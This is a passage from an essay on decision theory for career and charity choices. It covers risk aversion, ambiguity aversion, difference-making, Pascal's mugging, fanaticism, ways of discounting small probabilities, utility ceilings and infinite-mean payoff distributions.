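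It isn't always obvious whether a programme is insurance, even if it reduces the risk of human extinction, because some futures could be far worse than extinction. In Pettigrew's model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness, worth 10¹⁹ units, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery, worth −10¹⁹. It has a 1% chance of dying out within a century. Most of the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth only 10¹¹ units. Preventing extinction raises the probability of every longer future in the same proportion. Lowering the extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion units on average, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

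A person with r(p) = p¹·⁵ gets the opposite answer. The weight of the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much, so the formula ranks hastening extinction above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing it. This level of caution isn't extreme, since the same person would value a 50% chance of 100 units at 35 and the original venture at 3.5.

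Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the assumptions about value that produced it, or the idea that only consequences matter. It could just as well be a reason to reject using a risk-avoidant rule for such choices. The result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it depends on other guesses. If art, knowledge and the like make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, this person should prevent extinction, although at an exponent of 1.6 even eight times isn't enough. She should also prevent it if the miserable future has a probability of 1 in a billion, and nobody can say whether 1 in 10 million is a better guess.

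### When the odds are unknown

The founder in these examples knows her odds, but real founders don't. Many people dislike that kind of ignorance in itself. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins the prize. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and it is hard to reconcile with expected utility, because red and black can't both have a probability below one half in the second urn.

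A common model of ambiguity aversion starts with the range of probabilities a person finds credible. She calculates the option's expected value under the most and least favourable of them, then takes a weighted average, with weight α on the higher value and 1 − α on the lower. She is ambiguity-averse if α is below one half. Suppose the founder thinks the chance of the big success could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. The venture's expected value then lies between 6.5 and 42.5 units. With an α of 0.25 it is worth 15.5, and she prefers the steady post only if α is below about 0.1. If she is also risk-avoidant, with r(p) = p², the venture is worth between 0.4 and 1.3, and she takes the steady post whatever her α.

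In Buchak's comparison, ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme over the insurance and the lottery, because nobody knows how much a campaign or a space programme changes the odds. It gives no reason to prefer the insurance to the lottery, or the reverse. Someone who is both risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse will rank the lottery last, but her choice between the insurance and the steady programme depends on which attitude is stronger. Ambiguity aversion also favours the steady programme only if its effects are as predictable as they look, which is doubtful even for bed nets once their long-run effects count.

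### The good one does oneself

Many donors prefer bed nets to preventing human extinction, and prefer several charities to one, even when they accept that the alternative has the higher expected value. They often explain this by risk aversion. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this explanation works only if the donors are averse to risk in the good they do themselves. A donor who splits $1,000 between two charities, each with an independent even chance of doing no good, cuts her chance of doing no good from 50% to 25%. Money spent on preventing extinction will almost certainly change nothing, so it is risky for a donor who wants to do good herself, whereas a donor concerned with how the world goes would see extinction as the risk.

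The table illustrates the difference by giving the value of each version of the venture to three people, two of whom have r(p) = p². The steady post is worth 10 to all three.

| Attitude | Big success is a new good | Big success prevents an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Risk-avoidant about the world | 0.7 | 40.2 |
| Risk-avoidant about her own contribution | 0.7 | 0.7 |

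The figure of 0.7 for the person who cares about the world assumes that everything else about the world is certain. If the rest of the world is very uncertain, her valuation moves towards the average.

Greaves and colleagues think difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. In one of their examples, a fair coin determines how good the world is, and an agent can do nothing, choose A or choose B. B's better result is 25.

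| Option | World on heads | World on tails | Agent's contribution on heads | Agent's contribution on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Under A, the world has an even chance of being worth 10 or 20. Under B, it has an even chance of being worth 10 or 25. B stochastically dominates A, which means that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance for some level. Nobody who cared only about the world, however cautious, would choose A. But an agent who looks at her own contribution sees a sure 10 against an even chance of 25 or nothing. With r(p) = p² she values B at 6.25 and chooses A. She goes on choosing A until B's better result reaches 40, and so does someone who takes the square root of her own contribution. (Greaves and colleagues put the switching point for the square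 root at 22.5, which seems to be a slip.)

In another example, two rescuers each choose between a safe and a risky plan. The safe plan saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. The risky plan has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both rescuers choose it, exactly one will succeed. Each rescuer is averse to risk in the good she does herself, so she picks the safe plan if x is small enough. Together they save four lives and do harm equivalent to losing 2x lives. If both had chosen the risky plan, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm.

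The same thing could happen with careers. Suppose a hundred people can each try the venture, and it is certain that one of them will achieve 2,000 units and nine others will achieve 50 each, but nobody knows who. Each person faces the usual odds. If they all apply r(p) = p² to their own contributions, they all take the steady post and together produce 1,000 units, when they could have been sure of 2,450. Real ventures don't come with such a guarantee, though a thousand independent ones come close.

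Well-meaning people can reach a bad joint result for other reasons, such as wrong beliefs about what the others will do. But Greaves and colleagues prove that if everyone shares the same probabilities and maximises the same expected value, the best joint plan is always stable, because nobody can raise that value by departing from it alone. The rescuers have no false beliefs and agree about what is good, so they miss the best joint plan only because of their attitude to their own records.

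Ambiguity aversion leads to the same problem. Suppose two people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and one on red. Each can choose an urn with known proportions of the two colours, where a win saves ten lives, or an urn with unknown proportions, where a win saves slightly more. Both prefer the known urn, but if both chose the other, one of them would be sure to win and save the extra lives.

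### In defence of making a difference

The research group Rethink Priorities has defended difference-making risk aversion, without fully endorsing it, partly as a rule of thumb. A person can reasonably guess what her own work will add but has no idea how good the world will be in total, so she may do better by avoiding actions that are probably useless or harmful. This defence depends on how often the rule leads to dominated choices like A. In the coin example, B did its good exactly when the world was otherwise worse off. If the venture's success is independent of how the rest of the world goes, and the rest of the world isn't too uncertain, a founder who prefers the steady post to the venture isn't choosing a dominated option.

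Another part of the defence is that making a difference matters in its own right. People judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home by luck, and many would give more credit for good that happened than for good that might have. If a philanthropist moved millions from malnourished children to farmed insects that she thought had a 1% chance of being sentient, many people would also protest that she had almost certainly wasted the money. Because the gamble is hers, they can't be protesting to improve their own records.

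These intuitions are common, but they aren't enough to justify choosing the steady post. The objection about the insects may be to tiny probabilities, in which case it applies equally to a gamble with the world's total good. And if what matters is that the community makes a difference, people should be cautious about the community's results. A thousand independent founders would almost certainly do more good in total than a thousand people in steady posts, so a community that is risk-averse about its joint contribution should want many of its members to try the venture.

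The online essay *Better difference-making views* is sympathetic to the attitude but objects to the usual versions of it, because they compare every option with a fixed default such as doing nothing. Almost any action could backfire, and the possible losses count for more than the possible gains, so the rule tends to favour inaction. It also favours whatever a person already plans to do. A founder with r(p) = p² who is about to start the venture would value switching to the steady post at −38, because of the small chance of giving up 2,000 units. If she were about to take the steady post, she would value switching to the venture at −9. Under this rule, she should keep to her existing plan in both cases.

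One remedy in the essay is to make the comparison in both directions and subtract. On these numbers that favours the venture by 29 units, so a person can be risk-averse about differences and still take the long shot. Another remedy discounts both very large gains and very large losses. The steady post wins if the discount begins at around 100 units, and the venture wins if it begins at around 1,000. A further proposal pairs the worst result of each option with the worst result of doing nothing, the second worst with the second worst, and so on. This fixes the coin example, where B now counts as adding 10 or 15 and A as adding 10 either way. But according to the essay, it also gives up much of the attitude's appeal, because the numbers no longer describe what the agent would have changed in any actual case.

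Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people with these preferences want their lives to be meaningful. Someone who has saved hundreds of children has done something significant, while someone who spent forty years trying to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen may feel she sacrificed a great deal for nothing. They don't call this wish immoral, but they argue that if the meaning was supposed to come from being benevolent, it makes little sense to seek it by choosing what is worse for the world.

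That seems right for a person who describes her aim as doing the most good. It doesn't apply to someone who says openly that she also wants to see results in her lifetime. She is risk-averse about her own life, like the founder who wants a salary, and can legitimately choose the steady post for personal reasons. But she should not tell others that it is the better way to help.

### Choosing on other people's behalf

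People who do good mostly gamble with other people's welfare, which might be a reason for extra caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how AI models handle gambles, notes from earlier research that people are often more risk-averse when they choose for others. Buchak thinks that unless we know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them with the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, if an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm, which heat would cure, or a pulled muscle, which heat would make agonising, we should apply ice, which is tolerable in both cases. She puts the limit of reasonable caution near the point where a person gives the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half.

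Pettigrew accepts a weaker version, in which cautious people's preferences get extra weight only when a choice could harm someone, and even then don't automatically prevail. A climbing leader should turn back if three of her eight companions think the summit isn't worth the danger, but a traveller may pick the less predictable of two pleasant cities for herself and a cautious friend. This version may not give cautious preferences extra weight in the plain venture, which at worst does nothing, but it does in the one with a small chance of disaster.

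Mogensen doubts that respecting other people's attitudes to risk gives a workable rule for large groups. Suppose two people, both with r(p) = p², can have 5 units of welfare each, or let a coin decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Each values the coin toss at 2.75, so both prefer the 5. But the total is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it, so someone who judges by total welfare sees no risk and tosses the coin. Deferring to the two people means choosing a total that is certain to be lower. And when the choice affects which people will ever exist, as it does in Pettigrew's model, Mogensen knows of no way to combine people's attitudes that gives acceptable results.

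Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, draws the opposite lesson from the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. He argues that a person may be cautious about her own prospects but should maximise the expected value of other people's welfare. The point of view of the people affected gives one reason to agree with him. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, describes an official who can save 400 of 1,000 patients for certain, or take an even chance of saving all or none. Zhao expects many people to choose the 400. But if nobody knows which patients would be among them, each patient has a 40% chance of living under the safe plan and a 50% chance under the risky one, so every patient, however cautious, would want the official to take the risk.

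If both paths would help people from the same large population, each person would be 2.45 times as likely to benefit from the venture. If the steady post would instead help patients who already have appointments, those patients would want her to stay.

Zhao argues from long series of choices. If the official faced the same choice a hundred times, always taking the risky plan would have only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always taking the safe one, and nearly everyone would prefer it as a policy. Choices that affect other people rarely repeat exactly, but each belongs to a long series of different gambles that a person, or people collectively, will face. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would want to follow expected value across the whole series, and that each choice should follow the policy they would want for the series.

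Zhao's argument works for the venture, but only with a series much longer than a career. Someone with r(p) = p² values one venture at 0.7 but would value the combined result of 50 independent ventures at about 525 units, more than the 500 from 50 steady posts. No founder makes 50 attempts, so the series has to include other people's, and it matters again whether she cares about the total or about her own part in it. The argument is strong if she cares about the total, provided the ventures don't all depend on one mistaken assumption, but if she cares about her own part, she has no reason to count other people's successes.

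### How donors treat uncertain charities

Experiments suggest that donors prefer reliable charities, though perhaps for reasons other than risk aversion. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, paid a representative sample of British adults small sums and let them give some of the money to either a charity with predictable results, such as one distributing bed nets, or one working to prevent a rare disaster, such as nuclear war. Of the 1,245 people analysed, 36% gave something, and 85% of those donors chose the predictable charity.

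In a game with cash prizes, 84% of the sample were risk-averse. But neither their attitude to risk nor their attitude to ambiguity predicted which charity they chose. People who gave to an uncertain charity also tended to rate its impact higher. Many donors may have doubted that the uncertain charities did much good, in which case risk aversion is the wrong explanation for their choices. The stakes were under a pound, so people may behave differently when choosing a career.

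Another experiment gives a reason to distrust people's own explanations. According to *A Model of Justification* (2020), Exley found in 2016 that people kept more money for themselves when either the charity's payment or their own was risky and the other was certain. No consistent attitude to risk can explain both results. *I Choose For You* (2026) summarises the finding as people using risk as an excuse for selfishness.

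The steady post usually offers a better salary and a quieter life as well as a sure 10 units of good, so a person who cites risk when she chooses it might be making the same kind of excuse. She could test this by asking which path she would want a stranger with the same odds and abilities to take, if the choice did not affect her own life. If she would want the stranger to choose the venture, her caution is probably about her own life rather than about how much good she does.

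## Very small chances of very large value

A founder who takes the venture relies on a 1 in 100 chance. Philosophers who argue about tiny probabilities mostly discuss far smaller ones. The table compares some estimates for careers with the odds in three thought experiments.

| Case | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| A former Oxford union president who pursues politics becomes an MP | 1 in 3 |
| The venture's big success | 1 in 100 |
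| A union president still at Oxford becomes prime minister | 1 in 300 to 1 in 500 |
| Founders who seek venture capital end up with shares worth over $100 million | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 26,000 |
| One career prevents human extinction, optimistic estimate | 1 in 2 million |
| One career prevents human extinction, cautious estimate | 1 in 5 billion |
| Pascal's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| The devil's last ticket pays out | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
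| Dyson's Wager pays off | as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

The row for company founders multiplies the 0.2% to 4% chance of getting venture capital that Tomasik quotes by the 1.9% of funded companies that did this well. The two rows on extinction use figures that Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes from earlier work. On the optimistic figure, $100 billion would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. On the cautious one, $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the 0.1% risk of extinction from biotechnology this century. Both rows assume that a career is worth $5 million of spending and that every dollar achieves the same, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

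Even on the cautious estimate, a career spent preventing extinction is two million times as likely to matter as the mugger is to pay.

### Pascal's mugging

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the case in a blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doubts he would get the money, and the larger the sum, the more he doubts it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. That is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

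Pascal could escape if his confidence in the promise fell as fast as the promised reward grew, because an offer ten times as large is better only if it is more than a tenth as credible. But expected value theory doesn't guarantee that his confidence will fall that fast. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose another escape, the "many muggers" response. They argue that if Pascal can't rule out that the mugger will reward him for paying, he also can't rule out that someone else will reward him just as richly for refusing, and the two possibilities cancel out.

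This works well when the only evidence for the reward is that nobody can disprove it, but less well when there is a specific reason to think that one action makes a good outcome more likely. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who has noticed this and wants Pascal to buy him a pint. Instead of magic, he appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that everyday actions affect it. If 10¹⁷ people could live in the future, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that the pint saves them all would be worth 100 lives in expectation.

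People who work on unlikely catastrophes often hear that they have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. According to the Forum's entry, though, the case for their work has the same structure as the case for voting, which few people regard as a mugging. Thornley (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, where a few companies do most of the development and a determined person can get close to the people who run them.

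These cases differ from the mugging in the evidence behind their probabilities as well as in the size of those probabilities. Shulman estimated the odds of becoming prime minister by counting people. Nobody can count honest muggers with magical powers, so Pascal's number reflects only his reluctance to say "impossible". A career argument starts to resemble a mugging when its probability has no better support than that, and when the arguer would have been just as confident of a larger prize.

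### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for a precise claim. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as follows. For any sure good v, however large, and any probability ε above zero, however small, there is some finite value V such that

an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

V can be as large as needed. Wilkinson's own example, Dyson's Wager, makes the prize infinite. In it, a donor can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful minds run on an exotic form of matter in the far future.

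Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is a fanatic in this sense. For them, a 1 in a million chance beats the steady post's 10 units if the prize is above 10 million units. But fanaticism doesn't require risk neutrality. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² would also take the chance, but only for a prize above 10 trillion units. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that risk aversion of Buchak's kind can't prevent fanaticism by itself unless it gives small probabilities practically no weight.

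Their main argument starts with a person on her deathbed. God has given her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years and works with probability 0.999, then to swap that one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only a thousandth of its current size, so each looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, she has given up a certain year of life for a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so she will almost certainly die.

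Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory for comparing gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism, accepts the last ticket in place of the first, at least if the prize is big enough.
- Timidity rejects some swap along the way. At some point a slightly smaller chance isn't worth taking for any finite prize.
- Intransitivity approves each swap but not the result, so that A is better than B and B better than C, yet A is not better than C.

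Beckstead and Thomas try to show that timidity, which lets one simply stop swapping, is harder to accept than it may look. They use an example in which each step gives up little. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of working, in which case it will save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% risk of a fault, in which case it will save 999. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 with the fault. Each redesign multiplies the possible gain by ten, at a 1 in 1,000 risk of saving one fewer life. After 1,000 redesigns, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives, but saves nobody if the fault occurs. A timid person must say at some point that this is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

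The argument is strong, but it puts little limit on where a timid person has to stop. The devil's ticket still has a 50% chance of working after 693 swaps, a 1% chance after about 4,600 and a 1 in a million chance after about 13,800. Someone could accept all of those swaps and refuse only much later.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson defends fanaticism by showing what its opponents must accept. Someone who denies it thinks that, for some small probability ε and some good v, a chance ε of a prize is never better than getting v for certain, however large the prize. Now add the same fixed amount of value b to every outcome of both options, such as the value of all the lives people led in ancient Egypt. She can't affect those lives, so they shouldn't alter her ranking. If they do, she may have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

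Suppose she agrees that a known b never alters her ranking. But she doesn't know how good life in ancient Egypt was, so b is itself a gamble, and Wilkinson proves that for some ways of being uncertain the long shot plus Egypt stochastically dominates the sure thing plus Egypt. For any given level of total value, the sure v helps her reach it only if Egypt falls short by no more than v. The long shot helps whenever it pays off and Egypt falls short by any amount. If her uncertainty about Egypt is spread widely enough, the sure v is less likely to help than the long shot at every level. So her verdict now depends on how unsure she is about ancient Egypt, which Wilkinson finds absurd.

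The problem gets worse if she could do the research. Wilkinson moves the example to the Indus Valley civilisation, because archaeologists still have much to learn about it. While she is uncertain how good life was there, she must prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that if she spent years finding out exactly how good it was, she would stop preferring the long shot, whatever she discovered. Wilkinson thinks a rational person should simply adopt the conclusion she is sure to reach, and that only fanaticism lets her do so without past events themselves changing how she ranks the options.

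One can resist the Egyptian argument by denying that distant facts are irrelevant. In Tarsney's example, a black hole will destroy the Earth, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft designs. Two theories of physics are equally likely. The first design works only if the first theory is true, and the universe is then full of other civilisations. The second works only if the second theory is true, and humanity is then alone. The choice of design doesn't change anyone's chances of survival, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to choose the second, because the universe will then almost certainly contain some flourishing civilisation whichever theory is true. He uses the example against a different argument for fanaticism, but it also weakens the Egyptian one. If civilisations beyond anyone's reach can properly influence a choice, perhaps lives in the past can too.

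That reply doesn't remove the oddity of the Indus Valley case, where the preference disappears whatever the research finds. Wilkinson seems right that anti-fanatics must accept some strange results. Thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about whether those are stranger than giving up a billion lives for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. Wilkinson warns against trusting intuition here, because people handle even ordinary small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

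### Ignoring small chances

The simplest way to avoid gambling on very small chances of very large value is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton defends this approach, arguing that people who maximize expected utility in such cases will very likely end up needlessly poor and close to death. A person lives only once, so she can't count on the long run to make up her losses. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for choices about one's own life than for choices about doing good, because many people's attempts to do good add up.

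There is no natural place to set the threshold. The Count of Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man will die within a day, a risk such men ignore. Monton's own threshold is around 1 in 2 quadrillion. The two differ by a factor of 200 billion, and most of the disputed career odds lie between them. A threshold also applies to disasters, so a founder who used Buffon's would ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance that her laboratory starts a pandemic.

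The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a threshold by arguing that no real person can be perfectly precise, so a rule that lets people ignore probabilities of zero must also let them ignore probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that if rules must tolerate small errors, Smith's rule must tolerate them too. A person who may ignore anything below ε may then ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, until she may ignore everything.

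How the possibilities are divided up causes more trouble, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. Suppose the founder ignores anything less likely than 1 in 1,000. Her big success has a 1 in 100 chance, so she counts it. Then she notices that this success could come from any one of twenty countries adopting her programme, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance and slightly different benefits. All twenty outcomes fall below her threshold, so the venture's value drops from 24.5 units to 4.5, although the venture itself hasn't changed. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) considers the extreme case, a lottery in which every outcome is improbable and none should be ignored. The paper argues that the method needs a procedure for telling harmless small probabilities from problematic ones, and that one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts.

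Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a total probability such as 1 in 1,000 at each end, except to break ties. The twenty countries no longer matter, because together they still make up the venture's best 1%. But under this method, a chance of helping 10⁸⁰ people just below the threshold can never be better than a chance of helping one person just above it, even if the two chances differ by a trillionth of a percent.

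The result can also be disastrous when many people each ignore their own small chance of success. If a million people each have an independent 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will succeed if they all try, but none of them would try if they all ignored chances that small. According to a summary of her paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen thinks that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but doesn't defeat the case for trying to improve the far future.

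### Putting a ceiling on utility

The other main remedy is to let utility rise with value but never pass a fixed limit. Suppose the utility of x years of happy life is x / (x + 1,000), which is one half at 1,000 years and approaches 1 as x grows. The person on her deathbed will then accept six of the devil's swaps and refuse the seventh. After six swaps she has a 99.4% chance of a million years. The utility of a million years is already about 0.999, so the gain from ten million years is too small to justify another 0.1% risk.

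A ceiling on value fits the axioms of expected utility, treats all outcomes alike however one describes them, and defeats the mugger's argument, since no promise can be worth more than the limit. Its drawbacks appear when things are going very well or very badly. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the ceiling, a person should refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if that means a second hour of misery on tails. The results are worse with suffering. If 10 trillion people suffering for a year is nearly as bad as anything can be, further victims hardly count, and an extra enjoyable day for one person could outweigh the suffering of almost any number of them.

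If the ceiling applies to the total good in the world, the importance of helping someone also depends on how much good exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty could then count as trivial because things are going well in distant galaxies.

A ceiling on value doesn't keep people away from long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that its past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and new benefits count for almost nothing. So the citizens may do better to help a few people if the theory is true, which is unlikely, than to help everyone if it is false.

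### Tarsney's middle position

In his book, Tarsney argues that both sides go too far. A full fanatic prefers some gambles, such as the St Petersburg game, to every one of their possible prizes. Other people can exploit that preference to lead her into choices that are certain to turn out worse than an alternative she had.

He first answers the anti-fanatic by distinguishing small probabilities from small changes in probability. Humanity may have a 90% chance of surviving the century without the work of someone trying to prevent extinction, and her work might raise that chance by a millionth of a percentage point. A rule that ignores outcomes below some probability has no effect here, because neither survival nor extinction is improbable. A ceiling on utility may even favour her work. If the future will probably be very good, saving one extra life adds very little utility, while a tiny cut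 in the risk of losing everything may add more.

So an anti-fanatic who wants to rule out such choices must also ignore small enough changes in probability. Tarsney proves that her preferences will then be cyclic. Suppose she always prefers a sure gain of 10 units to any change that affects only a 1 in 1,000 chance. There are 1,000 equally likely futures, and she is offered 10 units in every future in exchange for losing 10,000 units in the first. She accepts, since the loss affects only one future in a thousand. She then accepts the same offer for the second future, and so on to the last. Every future has now gained and lost 10,000 units, so she is back where she started, although she thought each of the 1,000 steps was an improvement.

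Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes toward very small chances of very large value. A person may have a utility function with a ceiling, as high or as low as she likes. She may also leave some of her preferences open, and so be neither a fanatic nor an anti-fanatic. But she may not take fanaticism or anti-fanaticism to its fullest extent. He calls this position permissivism and admits that some readers will think it permits too much.

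Tarsney thinks it permits less in practice than it seems to. Someone who cares about the total of everyone's welfare, counted equally, is very uncertain about the part of that total she can't affect, by billions of lives even if she counts only past humans. With that much uncertainty and heavy enough tails, options with a higher expected value will often stochastically dominate the others, as in Wilkinson's Egyptian example. Wilkinson uses this result as an objection to anti-fanaticism, while Tarsney uses it as guidance for choosing between options.

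His rough rule is that a long shot with astronomical stakes dominates a sure gain when its chance of success exceeds the sure gain divided by the width of the middle half of that uncertainty. If the middle half spans a billion lives, any chance above 1 in a billion beats saving one life for certain. Counting animals would widen the range and lower the chance required.

By his estimates, giving money to prevent extinction instead of to proven health charities very probably passes the test. Other demands fail it, such as wearing full protective equipment to work because you might be carrying a new pathogen that will end humanity if you pass it on. Expected value could require this if enough future lives are at stake, but the chance is so small relative to the sacrifice that you may rationally refuse.

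### What matters for a career

At odds of 1 in 100, hardly any of this matters. Neither Buffon's threshold nor Monton's changes the venture's 24.5 units. A ceiling on utility favours the steady post only if it applies to the founder's own contribution and is low. If the utility of doing x units of good is x / (x + K), the steady post wins when K is below about 790, which makes the 2,000-unit success worth at most about 12 times as much to her as the 50-unit one, instead of 40 times. That is ordinary risk aversion about her own contribution, which she can judge without any view about fanaticism. Whether the 1% is right matters more. A reader of the essay *On expected utility, part 2* said that in a real emergency he might save one life for certain instead of taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000, because he would doubt the 1%. He said the gamble looked much better once he imagined being sure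 of that figure.

Suppose another path has a 1 in a million chance of doing 20 million units of good and otherwise does none. Its expected value is 20 units, twice the steady post's. Buffon would ignore a chance this small and take the steady post, but Monton would not ignore it. If Tarsney is right about background uncertainty, someone who cares about the total good should take the risky path, whatever she thinks of fanaticism. The argument fails for someone who cares about the difference she herself makes, because her uncertainty about the rest of the world doesn't affect her own contribution.

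Intuition is a poor guide when chances are this small and payoffs this large. Greaves and MacAskill have compared long shots with wearing a seatbelt, which people do even though the danger on any one trip is tiny. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but that doesn't justify making any sacrifice for a 1 in a million chance of a huge payoff. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, and the risk it reduces is no longer tiny over a lifetime of trips. Devoting a career to a long shot, by contrast, is a large sacrifice that a person makes only once or twice.

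Estimating the chance is the bigger obstacle. The long shot beats the steady post only if its chance is better than 1 in 2 million, and it would take about three million attempts, all failures, to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in a million. No such record will exist for most careers. The founder has to rely on a model of how her work might tip the outcome, and an error in the model could easily be larger than her margin. So for most careers said to have a 1 in a million chance, the practical question is whether anyone has good grounds for that figure rather than 1 in a hundred million.

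The mugger, the devil's last ticket and Dyson's Wager are irrelevant to either choice. They test whether a theory holds in every conceivable case, and a person can choose a career without settling that. They could affect her decision only through an argument that lets the stakes grow without limit, and that argument would be as much a reason to leave the venture as to leave the steady post.

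## Payoffs with no finite average, and comparing options without one

Every option so far has had a finite expected value, even when nobody could estimate it well. If payoffs can grow without limit, some gambles have no finite expected value.

The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

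1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. A risk-neutral person should give up any finite sum to play, although three games in four pay 4 units or less. In dollars, few people would pay more than 20, according to Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. Bernoulli's answer was that money has logarithmic value, which makes the game worth $4 to someone with no other money. But if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected logarithm is infinite too. Only a ceiling on utility rules out every such game.

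In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, the player may also lose. If the first tails comes on toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The expected value would be the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches about 0.69 in that order. Adding one gain and then two losses each time gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Since there is no reason to prefer one order, the expected value is undefined. It stays undefined if every payoff rises by 1 unit, although that game is obviously better. A career with a heavy enough tail of both good and harm would have the same problem.

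### Averages that never settle

A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 has an infinite mean because results between 10 and 100 add as much to the mean as results between 1 and 10, and each later tenfold range adds the same amount again. If the index is below 1, each range adds more than the one before it.

Chen and Wang list data that seem to have such tails, including the returns on some technological innovations, losses from nuclear accidents and deaths in pandemics. Career payoffs may come close. If the top 1% receive 80% of the total, which is about the share among Y Combinator's founders, the Pareto index is 1.05. The two estimates for bestselling authors were 1.20 and 1.08. Errors as large as the gap between those estimates make it hard to tell whether the true index is above or below 1.

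Dividing by an uncertain cost can also produce an infinite mean. If a charity's cost per person helped is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1, the expected number of people helped per dollar is infinite, because the cost might be arbitrarily close to zero.

Any set of past cases has a finite average, even when the underlying distribution has none, but that average keeps rising as cases accumulate. With a minimum of 1 and an index of 0.5, the average is typically about 350 for 100 cases and 35,000 for 10,000 cases. The total is on average only about twice the largest case, however many cases there are.

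### The cap decides

Real results have an upper limit, because there are only so many people to help and so much money to make. This limit makes the mean finite. The table gives the mean of a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 after discarding all results above the limit.

| Cap | Index 1.5 | Index 1 | Index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.97 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1 million | 3.00 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
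| 1 billion | 3.00 | 20.7 | 31,600 |

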